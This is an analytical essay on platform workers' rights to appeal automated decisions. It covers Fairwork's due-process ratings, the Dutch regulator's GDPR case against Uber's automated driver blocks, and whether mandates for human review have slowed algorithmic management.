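The current criteria for work done in a particular place, such as driving and delivery, took effect on 15 October 2024. Fairwork's *Location-based Platform Work Principles* (2024) sets four conditions for the due-process point, and a platform must meet all of them:

- Workers can easily contact a human representative and get problems solved, and the platform replies within a reasonable time.
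- Workers can appeal low ratings, missing payments, deactivations and other penalties in a meaningful and effective way.
- Deactivated workers can still appeal after they lose access to the platform.
- Workers suffer no disadvantage for raising concerns or appealing.

The contract and the app must describe the contact channel and the appeal. A footnote adds that workers should be able to take an automated decision to a person for mediation.

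Tomasz's platform would probably fail. He could still press the appeal button after the app logged him out, which helps with the third condition. But he received only two standard messages, so the platform did not meet the first condition unless it offered another way to reach an employee.

None of the four conditions expressly requires the platform to give reasons for a decision. Fairwork's general description of fair management does mention reasons, and an early version of the criteria included them in the due-process point. Researchers may still consider whether a platform gives reasons, because drivers can hardly make a meaningful appeal if they have to guess what they are accused of. However, a platform can earn the point without showing that it explains its decisions well.

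Fairwork's criteria for human contact have become stricter. Fairwork previously asked for a channel to a human representative, and it now also requires that the channel be easy to use and effective at solving problems. A chat line whose staff can only repeat that a decision is final, which might have met the earlier requirement, should no longer be enough.

Fairwork's criteria concern human review after a decision has been made. They do not set a deadline in days, require a person to decide before a worker is deactivated, or require a different employee to hear the appeal. A platform could therefore earn the point and still breach Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive by letting software suspend workers before anyone reviews the decision.

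Fairwork rates online freelance platforms separately. It uses the same five principles but adapts the details to the type of work, according to *Improving working conditions in the digital economy* by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work. An undated version of the criteria for online work requires a documented channel to a human representative but does not add that the channel must be easily accessible and solve problems. The requirement is therefore weaker on paper, even though a freelancer who works entirely online can't go to a local office if the chat fails.

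### How many platforms earned the point

In the latest ratings for Germany, Poland and Spain, 6 of 21 platforms earned the due-process point. The table also includes the earlier German ratings because one platform has since lost the point.

| Ratings | Published | Earned the point | Did not earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany 2025 | July 2025 | 2 of 7: Flink, Lieferando | Bolt, Helpling, Uber, Uber Eats, Wolt |
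| Spain 2025 | November 2025 | 2 of 7: Cabify, Just Eat | Cuideo, Glovo, Livo, Taskrabbit, Uber |
| Poland 2025 | February 2026 | 3 of 7: Babysits, Glovo, Pyszne.pl | Bolt, Uber, Uber Eats, Wolt |
| Germany 2026 | June 2026 | 1 of 7: Flink | Bolt, Helpling, Lieferando, Uber, Uber Eats, Wolt |

In the latest ratings, four of the ten delivery entries earned the point, but only one of the six ride-hailing entries did, Cabify in Spain. Uber did not earn it in any of the three countries.

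In Spain, Fairwork (2025) found that almost all platforms let workers communicate with a person, but most could not show that this solved workers' problems or allowed them to appeal a penalty. In Poland, Fairwork reported in its 2024 ratings that every platform offered contact with human representatives, but only Glovo and Pyszne.pl showed proper due process. Fairwork (2026) later found no evidence that workers there could get human support within a reasonable time at Bolt, Uber, Uber Eats and Wolt.

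A platform can also get the point while doing badly on everything else. Babysits, a childcare platform, scored one out of ten in Poland. It could not show that its workers earned the minimum wage, but it got the point for due process because it answered their queries promptly and effectively.

Glovo earned the point in Poland but not in Spain. In Italy, the Garante fined Glovo's subsidiary Foodinho in November 2024, partly for failing to offer human intervention. A good result in one country is therefore weak evidence of how the same company treats appeals elsewhere.

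Fairwork's 2025 American ratings cover 13 platforms in ride-hailing, delivery, care and warehouse work. Fairwork (2025) found that some had taken steps to improve dispute resolution, but that an AI chatbot had replaced most human management for drivers and couriers. Workers use it to dispute their pay, report delays and ask for help in an emergency. Katie Wells, who led the American research, said the industry looks "more like a black box than a clear process" (Oxford Internet Institute, *New report reveals best and worst practices in the platform economy*). A chatbot could be a quick first step in an appeal, but Fairwork's current criteria require that the worker can also reach a person.

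### Why Lieferando gained the point and Wolt did not

Lieferando, the German branch of Just Eat Takeaway, and its competitor Wolt both deliver restaurant meals in Berlin. In the 2025 ratings, Lieferando scored four points, including the one for due process, and Wolt scored none.

Lieferando employed its couriers directly at the time. They could contact the company in several ways, and in cities with a local hub they could speak to someone in person. Fairwork concluded that Lieferando had effective communication channels and a clear, documented process for appealing deactivations and other penalties. Fairwork did not report how many couriers had appealed or how many had won.

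Wolt used both its own employees and couriers hired by subcontractors. The subcontracted couriers told the researchers that they had to take problems with pay or deactivation to the subcontractor. Many described difficulties, which varied by subcontractor. Some had no written contract in which to look up an appeal procedure. Wolt had begun to monitor its subcontractors but did not publish how.

A subcontractor may be unable to help a courier whom Wolt's app has blocked, because the software and the data belong to Wolt. Fairwork's criteria address this by holding the main platform responsible for working conditions at its subcontractors. Without that rule, a company could earn the point by offering a good appeal process to a few employees, even if most of its couriers had no access to it.

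Lieferando lost all its points a year later. It had begun testing subcontractors in the Berlin district of Spandau in March 2025, but the news came after Fairwork had collected its data, so the 2025 score covered only directly employed couriers. Fairwork warned at the time that the result might soon be out of date. *Keine fairen Arbeitsbedingungen bei Bolt, Wolt, Uber und Lieferando* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reports that Lieferando has since relied more and more on subcontractors. Its remaining employees may still have the same appeal process, but a growing share of the couriers work for subcontractors.

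Flink, which delivers groceries, was the only platform in the 2026 German sample that still employed its workers directly, and the only one that showed Fairwork (2026) a formal process for appealing deactivations. According to Jaruszewski, Flink's software records how many deliveries couriers make per hour and how customers rate them, but these records do not affect their pay or the orders they receive. Its couriers therefore have fewer automated decisions to appeal.

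Subcontracting does not rule out the point. Cabify earned it in Spain, although its drivers work for separate companies that hold the vehicle licences.

### What platforms changed after talking to Fairwork

Fairwork also uses its ratings to persuade companies to change. In its annual report for 2022, Fairwork (2023) counted 48 changes to management practices, including better appeal processes and new anti-discrimination policies.

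The translation platform Creative Words made 14 changes in 2023, including better access to appeals and clearer management decisions. According to Fairwork, it then became the first platform to meet every threshold for online work. Appen, whose workers include content moderators, made 15 changes, including more transparent appeals, but Fairwork (2025) still gave it only four points out of ten.

HRreview's *Online gig economy exposes global labour protection failures, Oxford study finds* reports that Fairwork has counted 56 changes at eight online platforms since 2023, some of them to dispute resolution, and estimates that up to two million workers could benefit.

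The number of changes is a poor measure of how much workers gained, because a clearer sentence in the contract and a new power for reviewers to restore accounts could each count as one change. It is also hard to know what a company would have done without Fairwork. Creative Words and Appen both organise online work, whereas Uber, Uber Eats, Bolt and Wolt scored no points in Germany in 2025 or 2026. Fairwork's own researchers think voluntary measures are not enough and want binding rules.

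### What the score can show

The due-process point is evidence that a platform has a working appeal channel, but it doesn't show how often appeals reach the right result. Fairwork looks beyond the written procedure by asking workers what happened when they used it, but 48 interviews across seven platforms are only about seven per platform. If a platform had wrongly deactivated one in ten of its workers, there would be a 48% chance that a random sample of seven included none of them (0.9 to the power of seven).

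Fairwork acknowledges that its interviews are case studies, which can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Workers whose accounts have been permanently closed may also be harder to find, although they know best whether someone locked out of the app can still appeal. An assessor would therefore need the platform's figures on reversed decisions and a sample of its case files as well as the Fairwork score.

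A missing point is ambiguous too. The platform may have no proper appeal, or it may have one that the researchers could not verify. Three companies raised versions of this objection in the Spanish report, and Fairwork published its replies:

- Cuideo, a care company, complained that missing information could look like a bad result. Fairwork answered that a missing point does not mean a company has failed to comply, and that Cuideo had not cooperated despite repeated attempts to involve it.
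- Cabify argued that the companies employing its drivers were responsible for their conditions, and that one of them, Vecttor, had proved full compliance. Fairwork replied that it rates conditions for everyone who drives through the app, and could not confirm that the other companies met the same standard.
- Glovo objected that the researchers had done their fieldwork before it finished moving its couriers to employment contracts in July 2025. It said that the new system included support from people, appeal protocols and records of each case. Fairwork promised to assess that system in its next report.

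Fairwork's replies leave some doubt about how many workers a platform has to cover. It told Cabify that the evidence must show compliance for the vast majority of workers, and ideally all, but told Cuideo that it needed certainty for 100%. A platform whose appeals work for 95% of its drivers could earn the point under the first standard but not the second.

Withholding the point when evidence is missing is reasonable because the company has records that workers don't. Otherwise, a platform could protect its score by refusing to answer. But a company that refused gets the same score as one whose appeals the researchers examined and found inadequate. Uber failed to earn the point in three countries, which makes a local gap in the research a less likely explanation, but the result would be the same if Uber had withheld evidence in all three.

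The samples also differ too much to rank countries. Three platforms earned the point in Poland and one in Germany, but two of the three in Poland were Babysits and Glovo, which the German researchers did not rate. Bolt, Uber, Uber Eats and Wolt were rated in both countries and did not earn the point in either. The Spanish sample includes hospital nurses and carers as well as drivers and couriers, because Fairwork chose platforms there for their importance and to cover different industries. Comparing the same company in successive years is more useful, provided that the criteria and the group of workers have stayed the same.

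## Whether review mandates have slowed automated management

In Fairwork's latest ratings for Germany, Poland and Spain, 15 of 21 platforms did not earn the point for due process, although Article 22 GDPR had applied for more than seven years. Such results bear on a wider dispute about how quickly AI will spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to spread slowly where its decisions have serious consequences, partly because laws and institutions hold it back. Platform work is a fair test of their argument because losing an account is a serious consequence and European law limits when software alone can impose it.

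### What the "normal technology" thesis claims

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factories gained little from electric power for decades, until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work around it. Similarly, a new AI method has little effect until it has been made into a product and people and organisations have changed their habits.

The essay's evidence on decisions about individuals is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most used simple statistical models that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor name safety as a major reason, because errors in complex models are hard to find in advance. For example, a sepsis detection tool from the company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They conclude that highly consequential tasks already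 have "extremely strong safety-related speed limits", often in the form of regulation, and predict that AI will continue to spread slowly in such tasks.

This claim covers only the newer methods, which were missing even though the 50 uses had multiplied. A platform that bans drivers using simple rules therefore fits the thesis, even if nobody reviews the bans. The essay also leaves open how much of the delay comes from law rather than unreliable software, and how long a law takes to have an effect.

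Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. On that reading, a government that fails to regulate ignores their advice without proving them wrong, which makes the thesis harder to test. In May 2026, they counted regulation as one of several speed limits and conceded that the US federal government is not good at ordinary policymaking, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

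Platform work is a useful test of review mandates because most other limits on how fast automated management spreads are weak there. The guide warns that "deployment is not diffusion", since millions of people can have access to a feature that hardly anyone uses. Drivers, however, can't opt out of a new fraud rule, which applies to everyone on the app as soon as the platform switches it on. A company that has always managed by software also has no old routines to replace. The remaining limits are the law and the harm caused by mistakes, and the blocked driver bears most of that harm.

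If the law is an effective brake, one would expect the following:

- Platforms waited for clear rules before they let software shut people out.
- They changed their conduct when regulators and courts applied the rules.
- People took over some of the decisions and did more than sign them.
- Review cost enough to influence which decisions platforms automated.

### Eight years from the rule to the fine

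The EU had restricted fully automated decisions since 1995, long before Uber was founded, but hardly anyone applied that provision. For years, platforms therefore had little reason to delay automated management, and they went ahead with it. Uber was already running its fraud engine, Mastermind, by the time Article 22 replaced the provision in 2018. The first incidents in the Dutch case date from the same year.

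| Date | Event | Time since the GDPR applied |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | The GDPR starts to apply | – |
| 2020 | French drivers' complaint reaches the CNIL | About 2 years |
| April 2021 | The AP starts investigating | Nearly 3 years |
| 2022 | Last incidents in the case | About 4 years |
| 11 December 2023 | The AP fines Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers | 5½ years |
| 17 August 2026 | The AP decides on the automated blocks | 8 years and 3 months |
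| 8 October 2026 | No final court decision on the fine | More than 8 years |

The CNIL gives the dates of the complaint and the 2023 fine, and Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million* gives the start of the investigation. Sterling gives the date of the 2026 decision, which the AP announced four days later.

Drivers waited more than eight years for the regulator to rule that Uber had broken the law. They waited about four years for the company to comply, if it stopped the blocks in 2022. The last incidents in the case date from that year, but it is unclear exactly when the blocks ended.

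If they did end that year, the fine can't have caused the change, because it came about four years later. The investigation might have caused it, but not immediately, because software was still blocking drivers at least eight months after the investigation began.

Uber may take much longer to pay the penalty. Its appeal against its previous Dutch fine suspended payment until a final decision, according to Euronews (2024). If the same applies now, Uber has not yet had to pay for the blocks.

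*Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests judging regulators by how fast they investigate, how often they enforce the law and how quickly they issue guidance. The AP does badly on speed, having taken five years and four months from the start of its investigation to reach a decision. It published its practical guide to meaningful human intervention in July 2025, seven years after the GDPR began to apply, although the European guidelines had already ruled out a "token gesture" in 2017. These measures assess the regulator's work, but finding out whether drivers got better decisions requires looking at the platforms.

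### What the platforms changed

The best evidence of a change is that the regulator that fined Uber accepts that the company changed its practices. According to the European Data Protection Board, Uber "has now stopped the violations". Uber says its policies include human reviews and allow drivers to dispute suspensions. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivation, so the practice most likely to have changed is the temporary blocking of drivers for suspected fraud.

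The Foodinho case is evidence against a slowdown. Most of the practices that the Garante penalised in 2021 were still in place in 2024, though a court had annulled the order for part of that time. By 2024 the automated score also covered about twice as many riders.

Even Uber's published statements do not establish whether people now make the decisions or only approve the software's. Suppose a platform's software flags 1,000 drivers a month and used to block all of them within a second. If the platform now blocks 990 after a median of one minute, without anyone contacting them, the human review is probably a formality. If it blocks 400 after a median of 25 minutes, and has heard from most of the others, people are changing the outcome. Uber should be able to produce these figures for 2021 and 2026 from its logs. Without them, its failure to earn Fairwork's due-process point in three countries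 is a reason to doubt that people make the decisions, though Fairwork examined contact and appeals, not the first decision.

Matching and pricing remain automated. The foundation WIE brought its 2026 class action over these systems, and the Platform Work Directive generally allows platforms to automate them. If platforms have reduced automation anywhere, it is in decisions to block accounts.

### What review costs

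Cost may explain why the law requires human review in one case but not the other. On a platform with 120,000 drivers, software that flags one driver in 200 would produce 600 cases a day. If an employee spends 15 minutes on each, the reviews would take 150 hours a day and cost about €1.6 million a year at €30 an hour.

A company of Uber's size would probably not redesign its software to save €1.6 million, but it also has to count the money fraudsters take while their cases await review.

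Having a person approve every ride, at one minute each and 15 rides per driver per day, would cost the same platform about €330 million a year, 200 times as much. Such a requirement would change how platforms work. The Directive instead requires a person for suspensions, where review costs little, so it was never likely to slow the rest of algorithmic management.

Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of requiring human approval for every AI decision. In most settings, they expect it to end in rubber-stamping or to lose out to a less safe alternative. They also argue that companies stop competing by cutting safety once regulation makes them bear the cost. Ben Green's criticism of human oversight supports their scepticism. Reviewing suspensions costs €1.6 million a year, which is too little for competition to be much of an excuse for avoiding it, particularly if the same rule binds every platform.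 Rubber-stamping is the greater danger, because a platform that cut each review from 15 minutes to one would save about €1.5 million of that cost.

They also object to laws that distinguish only between fully automated decisions and all others, because a company gets no credit for good audits and alarms. This criticism is fair when Article 22 is applied to ride matching, but weaker for suspensions, because a later audit does not help a driver whom the software has already blocked.

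### Whether the law was a brake

The best argument that review mandates have slowed automated management is that court cases and fines reveal only the companies that failed to comply. Suppose 20 platforms considered letting software deactivate drivers in 2018. Fifteen hired reviewers because of the GDPR, five went ahead without them, and regulators fined two of the five. The published decisions would show those two platforms but not the 15 that complied. Uber's risk team in Kraków could be an example of such caution, since Uber described it in court before any regulator had fined the company over automated decisions.

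Liability can deter platforms even when fines are rare. In the example with 120,000 drivers, the platform would have saved about €8.2 million by going without reviewers from 2018 to 2022. With a possible fine of €825 million, the expected fine outweighs that saving if the chance of being fined exceeds 1%.

Companies may not have thought the chance was that high. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites statistics that the Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023. At that rate, the expected fine would be about €250,000, far less than the saving. The rate covers all kinds of cases, and a large company facing a complaint from 171 drivers should expect a much higher one. Still, the AP had never imposed a fine of this size for automated decisions before August 2026. Companies knew about the 4% ceiling in 2018,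 but they had not seen a fine come close to it.

Similar rules now apply well beyond taxis and deliveries. PPC Land lists an Austrian decision of September 2025 against automated credit-scoring indicators, and a Berlin ruling of August 2026 against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers. Kenya's data regulator adopted a rule in 2026 that lets people take a contested decision to someone with the authority to reverse it. Other industries may also learn from the platform cases, but these examples don't show that they have, because the Austrian decision came before the Uber fine and the Berlin ruling came in the same month as the fine.

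The case that review mandates have not slowed automated management in general is stronger. Platforms introduced the software first and kept expanding while complaints and appeals went on. Most EU governments missed the Directive's deadline. Enforcement may also face political resistance. Sterling reports that in April a US State Department official called Europe's fines on American technology companies the "biggest single source of friction" in economic relations with the EU.

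The essay's comparison between transport and social media helps explain why the law covered account blocks before pay. When a vehicle crashes, the harm is fairly easy to attribute to a faulty product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Harm from a social media feed is much harder to attribute, and regulators acted slowly. An account block is like a crash, because the driver knows when he lost his income and which company did it. If a pay algorithm costs him €10 a day, the loss is harder to attribute, as with harm from a feed.

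Legal pressure can arrive late, even in the harder cases. *Unpacking the Public Health Turn in Internet Regulation* (Alvarez Ugarte, 2026) describes how Meta settled a suit by US state attorneys general and accepted design changes to protect minors. Platforms could likewise have to change their pay algorithms if WIE's action succeeds. On the evidence so far, the law probably helped bring people into some decisions about platform workers' accounts, after years of delay, while automated management as a whole continued to grow.

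### Other reasons to add people

Even that modest effect may have causes other than data protection law.

| Explanation | Where the change should appear | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | In Europe, for blocks that Article 22 covers | The last incidents in the Dutch case came after the complaint, the start of the investigation and the first Amsterdam rulings |
| Employment rulings | In countries whose courts gave drivers employment rights | The UK Supreme Court did so for Uber drivers in February 2021, but the Dutch case began with drivers in France |
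| Unions and publicity | Where drivers organised and the press took notice | Unions and associations brought the main cases, using the GDPR |
| Fraud costs | Worldwide, mainly in fraud blocks | Uber already planned manual review of doubtful cases in 2017 |

Employment rulings could lead a platform to use either more or less human management. If drivers have protection against unfair dismissal, the company needs someone who can justify a deactivation. But a company that wants its drivers to count as self-employed may prefer not to have managers who question them about their work.

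Fraud costs give a platform its own reason to correct bad rules, since an honest driver who can't work brings in no fares. These costs explain little about how platforms handle low ratings, because a platform usually loses nothing to fraud by waiting to act on them.

Union action is hardly a rival explanation, because it and Article 22 depended on each other. The article gave the ADCU and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme a much stronger case against automated blocks, and it might have gone as unused as the 1995 provision if such organisations had not invoked it. Few people would start a case on their own over a right they had never heard of. According to PPC Land's report on a survey the AP published in April 2026, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for human intervention.

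Some countries' late transposition of the Directive makes it possible to separate some of these causes. Suppose a platform operates in Estonia, which has adopted the required law, and in Germany, which has not. Between 2026 and 2027, its median time from flag to block rises by 20 minutes in Estonia and by five minutes in Germany. The GDPR, the Uber fine and the publicity affect both countries, so they could account for a five-minute rise in each. The remaining 15 minutes in Estonia would be a rough estimate of the Estonian law's effect.

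This comparison fails if the platform runs one procedure for the whole of Europe. Both countries would then show the same rise, and the estimated effect would be zero even if the Directive had caused the entire rise. Researchers would have to ask the platform when and why it changed the procedure.

### From driver accounts to medicine and finance

The Dutch case concerns software used before the release of ChatGPT, according to CPO Magazine's *Uber Draws Second-Largest Ever GDPR Fine Over Automated Driver Suspensions*. The case cannot show how long a hospital or a bank would hesitate before using a modern AI model. It is closer to the decision tools on Narayanan and Kapoor's list, most of which were simpler than Mastermind's combination of rules and machine learning.

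Medicine has stronger restraints on automation than platform work does. Narayanan and Kapoor mention malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices. A doctor who approves a wrong recommendation can be sued and lose their licence, whereas a platform's fraud reviewer has no professional licence to lose. Regulators can also keep a device off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe. Article 22 has no such approval stage, so its failure to delay automated blocks is little evidence about whether approval works for medical AI. Bad products can still reach patients, as Epic's sepsis tool did.

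The cited evidence that doctors have been careful is also too old to show much about what they do at the end of 2026. In the survey, about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, one percentage point more than in 2023.

Consumer credit is closer to platform work. A bank that wrongly rejects an applicant loses some interest, while the applicant may lose a home, so the person with the most to lose has no control over the software. Article 22 also applies to both industries. The eight-year delay in the Uber case is therefore a reasonable warning for credit.

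Automated trading needs controls other than human approval, because trades take a fraction of a second. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which high-speed trading is thought to have played a part, new curbs included circuit breakers that halt trading automatically. Ride matching could have a similar safeguard, such as an alarm when a group of drivers suddenly stops receiving offers.

Long delays matter more when the technology changes quickly. By 2026 the AP was judging policies that Uber said it had dropped years earlier. If a company replaced its AI model every six months, a decision after eight years would come 16 models later. The company could reasonably say that the ruling described a system it no longer used, and the regulator would have to start again.

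More capable AI could also change the review itself. A system that can write to Tomasz, find the tunnel on a map and draft the reasons would do most of the night-duty employee's work, perhaps more accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. But less advanced AI could still lead a platform to question the cost of its reviewers. Once software can investigate a case for a few cents, the employee's time makes up nearly all the cost of a review, and the platform has even more reason to cut that time.
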